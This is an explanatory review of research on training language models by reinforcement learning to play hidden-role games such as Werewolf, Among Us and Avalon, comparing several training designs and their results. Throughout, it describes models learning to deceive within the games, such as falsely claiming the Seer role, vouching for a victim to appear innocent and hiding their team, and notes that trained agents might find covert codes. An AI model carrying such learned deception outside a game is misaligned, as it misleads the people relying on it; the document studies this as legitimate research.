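# Training language models by reinforcement learning to play Werewolf, Among Us and other hidden-role games

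## Hidden-role games and what makes them hard to learn

In a hidden-role game, also commonly called a social deduction game, each player belongs to a secret team, and the players must infer the teams from talk, votes and events. Well-known examples include Werewolf (also known as Mafia), Avalon and Among Us. The larger team, the majority side, starts out not knowing who belongs to it. The smaller team, the hidden side, usually knows every identity and has to avoid detection.

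Researchers use these games to study deception and cooperation, among people and among programs. In recent years they have also used them to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model plays many games, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. The players talk in ordinary language, but the rules determine who wins, so researchers don't have to define in advance what makes a good argument.

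### How the games work

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary Villagers. The Seer and the Doctor are on the Villagers' side. Each round starts at night, when the Werewolves, who know each other, secretly choose someone to kill. The Seer chooses one player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor chooses one player to protect without knowing the Werewolves' target, and nobody dies if the two choices match. In the morning everyone learns who died, if anyone did. The survivors then speak in turn, and they may claim any role and share or withhold what they know. Each of them then votes for a suspect or abstains, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The Villagers win when both Werewolves are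 out, and the Werewolves win when they equal the other surviving players in number.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) built a text version of the video game Among Us. It has one impostor and, in the standard set-up, four crewmates, who move around a small grid of rooms. At each step a player receives a short description of the current room, listing who is there, who is leaving and which tasks remain. Crewmates carry out tasks and see nothing while doing them. The impostor can kill a crewmate in the same room and must then wait before killing again.

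Suppose Green, the impostor, kills Purple and walks out just as Yellow walks in. Yellow finds the body and reports it, which brings the surviving players together. Each speaks twice, in a random order, with at most 20 tokens per message (a token is a word or part of a word). Then they vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but nobody leaves if there is a tie. The crewmates win if they eject the impostor or finish all the tasks. The impostor wins once only one crewmate is left.

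Avalon replaces the killing with missions. In each of five rounds, a leader proposes a team, everyone votes on the proposal, and any hidden-side player on an approved team can make the mission fail. The majority side needs three successes. One of its members, Merlin, knows who the hidden players are, but the hidden side still wins if it guesses Merlin's identity at the end.

One Night Werewolf has one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles swap cards during the night, so a player can change teams without knowing it.

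Playing any of these games well takes three abilities. Majority-side players have to infer roles, as when Yellow must judge what Green's exit means. They also have to inform or persuade the others, because one correct vote out of four ejects nobody. The third ability, concealing one's own role, matters mainly for the hidden side, but a Seer who speaks up on the first day is an obvious target that night, and Merlin has to steer the group without being recognised.

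Players can check each other's claims more easily in some hidden-role games than in others. Sarkar and colleagues describe statements in Mafia as unfalsifiable. Similarly, a Werewolf player who claims to be the Seer and names a Werewolf is reporting something nobody else saw. In Among Us, "Green was leaving the room with the body" is a claim about an event in a shared space, and anyone who stood nearby can confirm or deny it. The difference is one of degree, because Werewolf players can still check a claim against the public record of votes and deaths, and if two players both claim to be the only Seer, at least one of them is lying. Checking claims also has limits in the text version of Among Us, where an impostor waiting in a room looks exactly like a crewmate doing a task, and crewmates see nothing while they work.

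### The training terms

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far, and writes by sampling one token at a time. If that text records everything a player has seen, said and done, the model can serve as a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each action or message based on what the player has observed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example turns. For example, in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first had small models copy stronger models' turns from games those models had won, which taught the small models to reply in the required format. Reinforcement learning needs no such examples because the policy plays complete games, or rollouts, and learns from a reward.

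The two reinforcement learning algorithms that matter most here differ in how they decide whether a result was good. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value function, which predicts from the current position how much reward will follow. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely and the others less likely, and PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It plays several rollouts from the same starting point and compares them with each other. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

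*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and the update raises the probability of what the policy did in rollouts with a positive advantage.

Researchers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting from the word probabilities of a reference model, typically the model from which training started. This helps keep messages in ordinary language. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In self-play, the model trains against itself or earlier versions of itself.

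### The game as a question with a hidden answer

Sarkar and colleagues start from a standard model, the partially observable Markov game, in which several players act in a changing situation that each of them sees only in part. Their version has these components:

- *n* players, a set of states *S* and a set of joint actions *A*;
- a transition function *P*, which gives the probability of each next state;
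- a reward function *r* for each player, with a discount *γ* on later rewards;
- an observation function *O*, which determines what each player sees;
- a set *Q* of possible answers to a question, and the correct answer *q*.

The paper adds the last line. The answers are actions in the game. In Among Us, *Q* is the set of possible votes and *q* is the vote for the impostor. Player *i* chooses actions using a policy π(*a* | τᵢ), where τᵢ is the private history of that player's observations and actions so far. Since observations, actions and messages are all text, the history is one long string that a language model can continue.

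The added question is useful because the software running the game has the correct answer, *q*, from the start. It can therefore measure π(*q* | τᵢ), the probability that a crewmate would vote for the true impostor, at any moment in the discussion, without a human or model judging the conversation. Sarkar and colleagues measure this probability before the discussion and after each message, and they base their training method on it. Other games fit the formal model less well. With two Werewolves, more than one vote is correct, and in One Night Werewolf the correct answer can change when cards move.

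### Why a win says little about a message

After the first death in five-player Among Us, the four survivors send eight messages and cast four votes. A player's full history often runs to tens of thousands of tokens. The plain reinforcement learning set-up of Sarkar and colleagues gives some reward for completed tasks, but otherwise only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which of the many actions deserve credit for the result.

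Voting makes hidden-role games harder to learn. As Sarkar and colleagues point out, a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because enough others picked the impostor. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks after a useless discussion. A player who learns to accuse the right person wins more often only if others vote the same way.

GRPO illustrates how hard it is to credit individual messages. In their GRPO training, He and colleagues play each starting deal eight times. If six rollouts end in a win, worth +1, and two in a loss, worth −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each win has an advantage of about +0.58 and each loss about −1.73. Every turn the policy took in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Training therefore makes a false accusation in a won game more likely and an accurate observation in a lost game a good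 deal less likely. If all eight rollouts end the same way, there is no difference to learn from. Over thousands of games the errors partly cancel, because helpful messages should turn up more often in wins, but the signal for any single message is weak.

### Agents before free conversation

Earlier learning agents avoided open-ended talk. Xu and colleagues describe the Werewolf agents of Wang and Kaneko (2018) as relying on predefined protocols in a simplified game. DeepRole, an Avalon agent from 2019, played without communication. It combined deduction about roles with counterfactual regret minimization, a method that gradually improves a strategy by comparing its results with those that better choices would have brought.

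*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) sets the problem in a two-dimensional world that resembles Among Us. Four crewmates collect fuel while one impostor tries to freeze them. In the voting phase, which lasts 25 time steps, players see each other's current votes and can change their own. These votes are their only explicit means of communication.

The researchers first trained agents with a standard actor-critic algorithm, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts reward. In all ten runs, the agents settled into a pattern where the impostor usually won by freezing the crewmates. The researchers then trained the crewmates' and impostor's networks to predict every player's role as well, and gave the critic the true roles during training but not during play. After these changes, the crewmates won mostly by voting in three runs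 and mostly by finishing their task in two, while the impostor still dominated in five.

Kopparapu and colleagues attribute the lopsided outcomes to a lack of useful signal for the losing team, which rarely experiences anything worth reinforcing once the other side wins quickly. In the runs where crewmates did well, they had learned to identify the impostor early in training. That supports training agents separately to infer roles, but the evidence is limited because both changes were introduced together and half the runs still failed. Each agent also trained with the same four co-players in the same roles throughout, so the crewmates may have learned the habits of one particular impostor.

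### What theory says about play with little information

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, study how well the majority side can do in principle. Their game has *R* players, *M* of them mafia. Each day a vote removes one player, and each night the mafia removes one citizen. Without a detective (the equivalent of the Seer), the citizens can do no better than eliminate a player at random, because the mafia can follow any scheme exactly as citizens would until it has a majority. To choose at random, each player announces a random number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is eliminated.

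Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, writes the mafia's chance of winning against *n* citizens with *m* members as a recursion:

*W*(*n*, *m*) = *n*/(*n*+*m*) · *W*(*n*−2, *m*) + *m*/(*n*+*m*) · *W*(*n*−1, *m*−1)

The first term covers a day when the vote eliminates a citizen, and the second covers a day when it eliminates a mafia member. A citizen dies at night in both cases. Braverman and colleagues prove that the two sides have comparable chances of winning when *M* is of the order of √*R*. Their proof uses the quantity *M*(*M*−1)/*R*, whose expected value stays the same from round to round under random elimination. In their simulations, the two sides have equal chances when *M* is near 0.64√*R*, or about 64 mafia members among 10,000 players. Yao accepts the square-root result but disputes how they state the theorem. In making this objection, Yao seems to hold the number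 of players fixed, while the theorem requires it to be sufficiently large.

By the same reasoning, the Villagers' odds are poor in small games. If the seven-player Werewolf game described earlier had no Seer or Doctor, four Villagers would face two Werewolves after the first night. If the Villagers eject someone at random each day, they must hit a Werewolf at the first vote (2 chances in 6) and again at the second (1 in 4), since a miss either time lets the Werewolves equal them in number the next night. They therefore win one game in twelve. They can only do better through special roles, a better use of abstentions, or Werewolves who give themselves away.

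Braverman and colleagues show that if there is one detective, the mafia needs a fixed share of all players, rather than a multiple of √*R*, to have a comparable chance of winning. The detective helps most by learning who the citizens are. In the paper's strategy, the detective privately sends a list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it and then asks to be eliminated. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves the list is genuine, and the listed citizens coordinate their votes from then on. The proof assumes secure private messages and anonymous ballots, which players around an ordinary table do not have.

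*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of optimal play. In a hidden-role equilibrium, the majority side commits first, choosing the joint plan that does best against a hidden side that knows the plan and responds as well as possible. The order matters because if the hidden side had to commit first, majority players could agree on a password and expose everyone who failed to say it.

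Small conventions can have the same effect. In one of their examples, two good players and one bad player elect a winner, and the good side can win at most two-thirds of the time. If the two good cards carry different labels, the good side can always win, because the players announce their labels and anyone whose claim is unique must be good. A group of agents that trains together could find such a code by chance and win without learning to reason about evidence.

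Carminati and colleagues also computed exact values for small versions of Avalon. With five players and no special roles, the majority side wins 30% of games under optimal play. Adding Merlin raises this to two thirds, which equals the chance that a random guess among the three good players misses Merlin. So under optimal play, Merlin can share his knowledge with the group without revealing anything about which good player he is. If Merlin cannot see one of the hidden players, Mordred, the majority's win rate falls to 41%.

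These results depend on private channels. If players can communicate privately, the hidden side is a minority that acts as one, and the number of players is fixed, an algorithm can find the value of a game in time polynomial in the size of its game tree. The majority side acts as though every member reported to a trusted mediator and received instructions back, with cryptographic protocols replacing the mediator. Carminati and colleagues therefore expect optimal play to involve messages that look nothing like natural language. If players can only talk in public, as they do in most of these games, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can compute the value of such a game in finite time.

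## What the learning algorithm controls: choosing among messages or writing them

Nobody has a practical way to compute optimal play when all talk is public, so researchers train players on games instead. They first have to decide how much of the language the training can change. In the most restricted design, a frozen language model proposes a few messages, and training only affects which of them the player sends. In the least restricted design, training adjusts the probability of every token the model writes. Two other designs lie in between, and a single turn of Werewolf shows how the four differ.

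The players in the seven-player game are numbered 0 to 6. Player 2 dies on the first night, and the survivors speak in numerical order. Player 1 claims to be the Seer and says that player 6 is a Werewolf. Player 3 also claims to be the Seer and says that player 2 was innocent. Player 5, an ordinary Villager, has to speak soon afterwards.

Player 1 really is the Seer, and players 3 and 6 are the Werewolves. Player 5 cannot know this, but might notice that player 3 has only vouched for the victim. Werewolves cannot kill one of their own, so the group already knows the victim was not a Werewolf, and a liar can safely vouch for them. A good message would point this out and ask everyone to vote for player 6.

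### Choosing from a fixed model's proposals

Xu and colleagues designed their 2024 Werewolf agent to address a weakness in language models that they call intrinsic bias. When they had GPT-4 play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, it reasoned correctly every time that it should choose at random, but still chose Rock too often. Language models show a similar bias in Werewolf. A Werewolf should pick its victim at random on the first night, but an untrained agent favoured player 0, so a Doctor who knew this could save player 0 every time.

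Their remedy leaves the language model alone and trains a small network to choose among its suggestions. A turn goes as follows:

1. The language model sorts the game record into facts, likely truths and likely deceptions. It guesses each player's role, rates how reliable that player is and cites the evidence.
2. It proposes three actions. For votes and night actions it lists all three at once. For statements it writes one at a time, and each new prompt asks for something strategically different from the ones before.
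3. An embedding model turns the situation and each proposal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network scores how well each proposal fits the situation, and a higher score makes that proposal more likely to be the one the agent uses.

Only the scoring network learns. It first imitates agents that run on the language model alone, then trains for 10 million steps with a multi-agent version of PPO. Winners receive +100 and losers −100, with small extra rewards during the game, such as +1 for voting for a Werewolf.

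In each training game, the current policy plays four of the seven seats, and fixed players drawn from a population play the other three. The population starts with six language-model agents prompted to follow particular styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser, and earlier versions of the policy join it as training goes on. Agents that trained against this population won 30% of their games as Villagers and 70% as Werewolves, compared with 26% and 66% for agents that trained by self-play alone. These differences are hardly larger than the reported uncertainty.

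Training did change the agent's habits. It came to choose its first kill almost at random. As the Doctor, it protected itself on the first night, which is the best choice, with probability 0.94, up from 0.62. When two players claimed to be the Seer, the untrained agent abstained from voting 69% of the time, a habit that matters for player 5. The trained agent abstained much less often.

Without the trained policy, the language model chose among its own three proposals, and the win rate fell to 23% as Villagers and 61% as Werewolves. These rates were about the same as with a single proposal, so having more options did not help without a trained way of choosing. In another test, the policy chose only votes and night actions, and the language model's statements were used without selection. This agent won 28% of games as Villagers and 66% as Werewolves. Choosing among statements therefore added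 about two percentage points for Villagers and four for Werewolves, with uncertainties of three to five points. For Villagers at least, most of what the policy learned seems to have been about whom to vote for and protect.

Xu and colleagues also tested the agent with 160 people. Twenty of them each played ten games with six copies of the agent. The other 140 formed teams of seven, and an AI agent took one seat in some of their games. Everyone knew which players were AI. When playing with six humans, the trained agent won 52% of its games, the same as a human in that seat, while the agent without the trained policy won 42%. Xu and colleagues call this human-level performance, but one player out of seven has only a limited effect on the result, and participants had to be adults fluent in English but didn't have to be experienced players.

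For player 5, the language model might propose waiting for more information, backing player 1, or asking both claimants to explain themselves. Training can teach the policy to back player 1 more often and to stop abstaining. But if none of the three proposals mentions that player 3 vouched only for the victim, the policy can't select a message that makes this point. Even if one does mention it, the policy receives that proposal only as a vector, which may be similar to the vector of a weaker argument for the same vote.

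One clear benefit of the separation is that the policy works with other language models. Xu and colleagues trained it on proposals from GPT-3.5 and then attached it to GPT-4 without further training. GPT-4's win rate as Villagers rose from 23% to 35%. The same policy raised the much weaker LLaMA-7B's win rate from 14% to 19%, still below GPT-4's 23% without the policy, so choosing better did not make up for LLaMA-7B's weaker proposals.

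### Grouping messages into strategies and solving a smaller game

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) aim to change the proposals as well. Their method, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), repeats three stages.

The first stage turns free speech into a short list of strategies. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays 1,000 games against itself. At each speaking turn it writes three different messages and sends one at random. An embedding model converts the messages into vectors, and the k-means algorithm groups nearby vectors into clusters. The first cycle uses three clusters for Werewolves and two for every other role, and each later cycle adds one.

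In one early cluster of Werewolf messages, the Werewolf pretended to be a villager. In another, it falsely claimed to be the Seer or the Doctor, and in a third, it accidentally revealed its role.

The second stage treats each cluster as a single move. Votes and night actions stay as they are, but a player now chooses "cluster 2" instead of composing a statement. That makes the game small enough for counterfactual regret minimization, the method that DeepRole used for Avalon. For each available move *a*, the algorithm keeps a running total of regret:

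*R*ₜ(*a*) = *R*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *u*(play *a*) − *u*(follow the current policy)

Here *u* is the expected payoff with everyone else's policy held fixed. A positive total means that the player would have done better by making that move more often. The next policy then chooses each move in proportion to its positive regret:

σ(*a*) = max(0, *R*(*a*)) / Σ max(0, *R*(*a′*))

If no move has positive regret, the policy chooses at random.

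Suppose player 5 has two clusters, "hold back" and "take a side", with regret totals of 70 and 30. The current policy therefore holds back 70% of the time. Now suppose holding back is worth −100 here and taking a side +20. The policy is worth 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 20 = −64. The total for holding back changes by −100 + 64 = −36 and falls to 34, while the total for taking a side changes by 20 + 64 = +84 and rises to 114. In the next round, player 5 takes a side 77% of the time.

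The full game tree is too large to search, so Xu, Gu and colleagues train a neural network for each role to estimate the regrets, and they search only a few moves ahead. They describe the resulting policies as near-optimal for the simplified game. That description is generous, because the usual proof that regret minimization approaches an equilibrium covers two-player zero-sum games in which each side remembers everything it has known. It doesn't cover a team of Villagers who don't know one another.

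The third stage carries the solution back into language, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Each speaking turn from the first stage supplies a game history *x* and three messages, and the regrets of their clusters determine which message counts as better. For a preferred message *y*⁺ and a rejected message *y*⁻, the standard DPO loss is

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

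In this formula, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π_ref is the model before this round of training. The loss falls as the preferred message becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under π_ref. The constant *β*, here 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. The fine-tuned model then plays new games, which supply new messages to cluster.

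Xu, Gu and colleagues write that the message with the lower regret value in each pair is labelled as preferred. But in their formula, high regret marks a move that the player should make more often, so this rule would train the model in the wrong direction. They may have meant regret in the everyday sense of having chosen badly. The agents improved from cycle to cycle, which would be surprising if the labels had been reversed.

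Against the final version of the agent, the first, second and third versions won 54%, 63% and 73% of games as Werewolves and 18%, 23% and 27% on the Villagers' side. The cluster of accidental confessions disappeared, and by the last cycle the Seer had begun asking all the Villagers to vote together against a strong suspect. The third version did only slightly better than the earlier selection agent, which won 69% as Werewolves and 25% on the Villagers' side against the same opponent. These differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties of around ten percentage points.

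Unlike selection, LSPO can improve the messages player 5 has to choose from. If taking a side turns out to be the better strategy, fine-tuning makes messages of that kind more likely, and the next cycle starts from better proposals. But a message that explains what is wrong with player 3's claim would probably land in the same cluster as one that just says "I believe player 1". Both would then have the same regret, so training would not favor the better argument. With two to four clusters for a Villager, LSPO may not even separate an accusation against player 3 from one against player 6.

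### Labelling single responses as good or bad

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, use neither the menu nor the clusters. Their method, MaKTO, evaluates each response in a game separately and trains the language model on those evaluations. They use a nine-player version of Werewolf with three Werewolves, three ordinary Villagers, a Seer, a Guard (who protects one player a night) and a Witch (who has one potion that saves a victim and one that kills).

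The model first learns by imitation. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games for training, over more than 1,000 hours of play, and wrote down their reasoning for each decision. Ye and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model from the open Qwen2.5 family on these games and on explanations of Werewolf slang and strategy, which produced a competent starting player.

That player then joined games with other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several fine-tuned open models, with roles assigned at random. The researchers sorted the responses from these games in three ways:

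- Fixed rules judge votes and night actions. Poisoning a Werewolf is desirable, and protecting one is unacceptable. A Villager's vote is desirable if it helps to eject a Werewolf and unacceptable if the Villager abstains or votes differently from the true Seer.
- The vote that follows a speech judges the speech. An ordinary Villager who receives no votes spoke well, and one whom the group ejects spoke badly. A Werewolf who survives the vote also spoke well.
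- A stronger language model checks whether a speech contradicts the public facts of the game.

DPO needs two responses to the same situation, but in a real game a player speaks only once per turn. Ye and colleagues therefore use Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which works with unpaired labels. It starts from the change in a response's log-probability since training began, *r* = log π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), and compares it with *z*₀, the average drift of the model from its starting point. The loss for a single response is

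- *λ*_D · (1 − σ(*β*(*r* − *z*₀))) if the response is desirable;
- *λ*_U · (1 − σ(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*))) if it is unacceptable.

Training pushes desirable responses above the average drift and unacceptable ones below it. The effect fades once a response is far on the correct side, because the logistic function flattens. The final data set had 12,000 desirable responses weighted at 0.7 and 8,000 unacceptable ones weighted at 1.0, so the two groups had almost equal total weight.

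In matches where one model played all the Villagers and another all the Werewolves, the 72-billion-parameter version of MaKTO won 61% of its games on average, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 23%. Much of the gain came from imitating expert games, since the model trained only by imitation already averaged 55%. When the two played each other, MaKTO won 58 games out of 100.

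Ye and colleagues also ran 20 games in which MaKTO controlled one whole side against people who had each played at least 1,000 games. It won five of ten as the Villagers and seven of ten as the Werewolves. These opponents were much stronger than the volunteers who played against the selection agent, but 12 wins out of 20 is consistent with a true win rate from about 36% to 81%. In another 30 games with humans and models mixed at random, MaKTO's win rate was 62% and the average human's was 54%.

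The human players also had to say whether each of the other participants was a person or an AI. They were right 48.9% of the time about MaKTO, 53.0% about the imitation-only model and 76.6% about GPT-4o, so copying experts accounts for nearly all of the human-like style.

Ye and colleagues compared two ways of assigning credit by training two versions of a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. One version was trained with a separate label for each step. For the other, every response in a won game was labelled desirable and every response in a lost game unacceptable. The version with step labels won 58% of the games between the two, and it won 63% of its games against GPT-4o, compared with 55% for the other version. Judging individual moves seems to help, although each figure again has an uncertainty of about five percentage points.

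MaKTO's labels are rough. If player 5 explains what is wrong with player 3's claim and nobody votes for player 5, the speech is labelled desirable. "I'm a Villager and I'll listen to the Seers" gets the same label if it attracts no votes. If the Werewolves persuade the group to eject player 5 because of the explanation, it is labelled unacceptable. MaKTO can teach a Villager to stay consistent with the facts, avoid suspicion and vote with the true Seer, but no label depends on whether a speech changed anyone's mind about another player.

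### Training every token

In the fourth design, the model writes a complete turn, often with private reasoning before the public message, and reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each token in it. PPO and GRPO both do this by maximizing, for each token *j*,

min( *ρ*ⱼ*A*ⱼ , clip(*ρ*ⱼ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ⱼ )

where *ρ*ⱼ is the token's new probability divided by its old one and *A*ⱼ is its advantage. The clip removes any incentive to move the ratio further than *ε*, typically 0.2, in a single update.

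Researchers can still choose what to reward. He and colleagues reward only wins, while Sarkar and colleagues reward correct suspicion and informative messages. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) trains only a separate model that refines messages.

Researchers also have to decide how to assign a reward to individual tokens. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have one model speak for every participant in a conversation and reward each participant at the end. They use PPO because GRPO compares independent attempts at the same task, and players who argue with each other in one game are not independent. Ordinary PPO treats the whole conversation as one long string, which makes the token-level estimates noisy. Their version first calculates an advantage for each turn, then distributes it over the tokens in that turn.

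A reward may also depend on only part of what the model writes. *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 3,000 speaking turns from recorded games. For each turn, the model writes eight responses, each containing its reasoning, its guesses about other players' roles with the evidence for them, and a speech. A correct guess earns +1 and a wrong one −1. To test the evidence behind a correct guess, a smaller model deletes a cited observation from the game record and guesses again. If the guess stays the same, the observation did not matter, and the response loses part of its reward.

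This method suits player 5 better than any of the earlier ones in one respect, because it rewards the model for working out that player 3 is lying and for citing the statement that revealed the lie. The speech is part of the same response, so the reward makes its tokens more likely too. But the reward doesn't depend on how the other players react to the speech, so a correct deduction scores the same whether or not the speech is convincing.

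If the reward measures a message's effect on other players, direct training could in principle distinguish between two wordings of the same argument, which LSPO would probably put in the same cluster. But direct training can only reinforce what the model already says occasionally. If player 5 never mentions the problem with player 3's claim in any of the sampled turns, training can't reinforce that observation.

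*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports the largest gain of any of these designs. Its agents' win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100% during training. The agents were rewarded for reading other players correctly and for influencing them, but not for winning. The figure cannot be compared with MaKTO's 61% or LSPO's 73%, because it measures progress during training and a win rate that high depends heavily on the opponents.

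### Cost, range and dependence on the base model

| Design | What training changes | What it can learn to say | Reported training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A small network that picks one of three proposals | Only what the fixed model proposes | 10 million policy steps, with calls to a commercial model |
| Strategy clusters (LSPO) | Regret networks, then an 8-billion-parameter language model | New messages, but with feedback only on the type of message | 1,000 self-play games to collect messages, then fine-tuning |
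| Labelled responses (MaKTO) | A 14- or 72-billion-parameter language model | New messages, within what the labelling rules reward | 331 expert games, 20,000 labels, and 32 A100 processors for the larger model |
| Direct training (CaM-Wolf) | Small added weight matrices in a 72-billion-parameter model | New messages, within what the reward measures | About 6 hours on 16 H20 processors |

Zhang and colleagues ran the only test that compares three of these designs on the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Each agent played 50 games on each side against a simple prompted agent that used the same model. The prompted agent won 50% of games against itself. The selection agent won 57%, LSPO 58% and CaM-Wolf 70%.

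With 100 games per agent, the uncertainty is about five points, so this test shows no difference between selection and LSPO. CaM-Wolf has a larger lead, but it is the researchers' own system. They list the selection agent among the prompting-only methods, so it is unclear whether they trained its policy. They also gave LSPO the same amount of training data as CaM-Wolf, which may be less than LSPO needs.

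The base model can matter as much as the design. When the opponent used GPT-4o, the selection agent also ran on GPT-4o and won 60% of games, the same as CaM-Wolf with Qwen. LSPO, still on Qwen, won 48%. Selection may be the sensible choice for someone who can only use the strongest available model through a paid interface, since the other designs need access to the model's weights. But each statement then takes four calls to the language model, one to assess the players and three to write proposals, while a directly trained model writes its turn in one call.

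Direct training also usually takes longer than the six hours it took for CaM-Wolf. Zhang and colleagues can score each sampled response without continuing the game, because they use only its text, the recorded game, the true roles and the smaller model's repeated guesses. A reward for winning or for changing votes requires the game to continue, with a model generating text for every other player.

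## Training on wins and losses alone

The simplest reward for a complete game is its result, which needs no judge and is available in any game with a winner. However, it gives every turn the same credit, whether or not the turn helped. Two papers from 2026 tested whether models can still learn from this reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* concludes that training on wins and losses does not reliably teach social deduction. In the other paper, He and colleagues cite that finding but conclude from their own experiments that the result of the game is a sufficient signal.

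### One trained seat in six games

In the outcome experiments of *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, the policy takes one seat and fixed pretrained models take all the others. The policy's role and team vary from game to game. It gets a reward of 1 if its side wins and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is its win rate.

The researchers ran this training separately in six games, including Werewolf, One Night Werewolf and Avalon. In Secret Hitler, players elect governments that enact policies, while a hidden team works against the rest. In Spyfall, everyone except a spy knows a secret location, and the players question each other about it. In Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, players use clues to identify a culprit.

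| Game | Average reward | Reward at the end | Also reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | not stated | 0.38 | peak of 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | close to the starting value | no sustained rise |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | start of 0.23 |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | highest average of the six |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | mostly flat |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.50 | peak of 0.75 |

The researchers interpret the Werewolf curve as evidence that the policy found useful ways to accuse and vote but could not play well consistently. Chance may explain much of the rise and fall. The peaks and end values for Werewolf, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception are all multiples of one eighth after rounding (0.88 is seven eighths and 0.38 is three eighths), which suggests that some points on these curves average as few as eight games. The paper doesn't give the number, but if it is eight, a policy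 that always had a 50% chance of winning would still score 0.88 or more about once in every 28 updates, and 0.38 or less in more than a third of them. The Werewolf run shows no lasting improvement, but the rise and fall may not mean that the policy learned something and then lost it.

The researchers also call Secret Hitler the clearest success and attribute it to the evidence that elections and policies provide about the hidden team. The win rate averaged 0.61 over the whole run and ended at 0.63, so the policy either improved very early or won about that often from the start. The high win rate alone therefore doesn't show that the policy improved. Avalon had a larger reported rise, from 0.23 to 0.39, but its average was only 0.25, so the policy must have spent most of the run near its starting level.

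The researchers attribute these unstable curves to the credit-assignment problem. They argue that a win rate is often better as a test of what a policy has learned than as its only source of feedback, and they use rewards for intermediate skills in the rest of the paper.

### The Assassin in Avalon

Another experiment kept the win-loss reward but gave the policy the same role in every game. The researchers did this for four Avalon roles: Merlin, a Servant (an ordinary member of the majority side), a Minion (an ordinary member of the hidden side) and the Assassin (the hidden-side player who makes the final guess about Merlin).

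Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its only feedback about Merlin's identity was the result of the game, but in many games that was enough, because once the majority side has completed three missions, the Assassin wins if it identifies Merlin and loses otherwise. The other three roles make no single decision that settles the game. Whether a Servant wins depends on many proposals, votes and arguments, most of them made by other players.

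The Assassin's responses also became much shorter during training. It often agreed with the others during discussions and missions, and left its one important decision for the end. This was a good strategy for the role, but it means the paper's clearest success with outcome training came from a player that learned to say very little. Short responses may also have made learning easier, because fewer irrelevant words received credit for each win.

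Mixing roles cannot be the whole reason for the poor results in Avalon. The Merlin, Servant and Minion policies in this experiment each had a fixed role, and their rewards still fluctuated without a clear rise. However, the researchers describe no repeat runs, so the contrast between the Assassin and the other roles could partly reflect luck.

### Imitating winners, then playing 50,000 games

He and colleagues trained their models on three games from *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games that He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, designed so that the rules alone decide every result. The three games are:

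- Werewolves, in which two Werewolves face a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary Villagers;
- Undercover, in which four players share a secret word and two have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner", and everyone describes their word before voting;
- Insider, in which four players try to find a secret word by asking yes/no questions, while a fifth already knows it. If anyone guesses the word, the group then votes on who the fifth player is.

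In the first of two training stages, the small models imitated turns from 292 games won by GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o, the two highest-rated models in *SocialGym*, or by Gemma-3-27B, the highest-rated model with open weights. The researchers discarded every turn from a losing side, so this stage already used the results of games. But it also gave the small models examples of how stronger models talk and vote, which a win-loss reward cannot provide.

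The second stage used GRPO. The policy took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. For each update, the researchers drew 36 deals, twelve from each game, with each deal fixing the seating, roles and random events. The policy played each deal eight times, for 288 games per update and about 52,000 over the 180 updates of the main run. The reward consisted of the game's result and a penalty for output that the game software could not read. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the imitation model.

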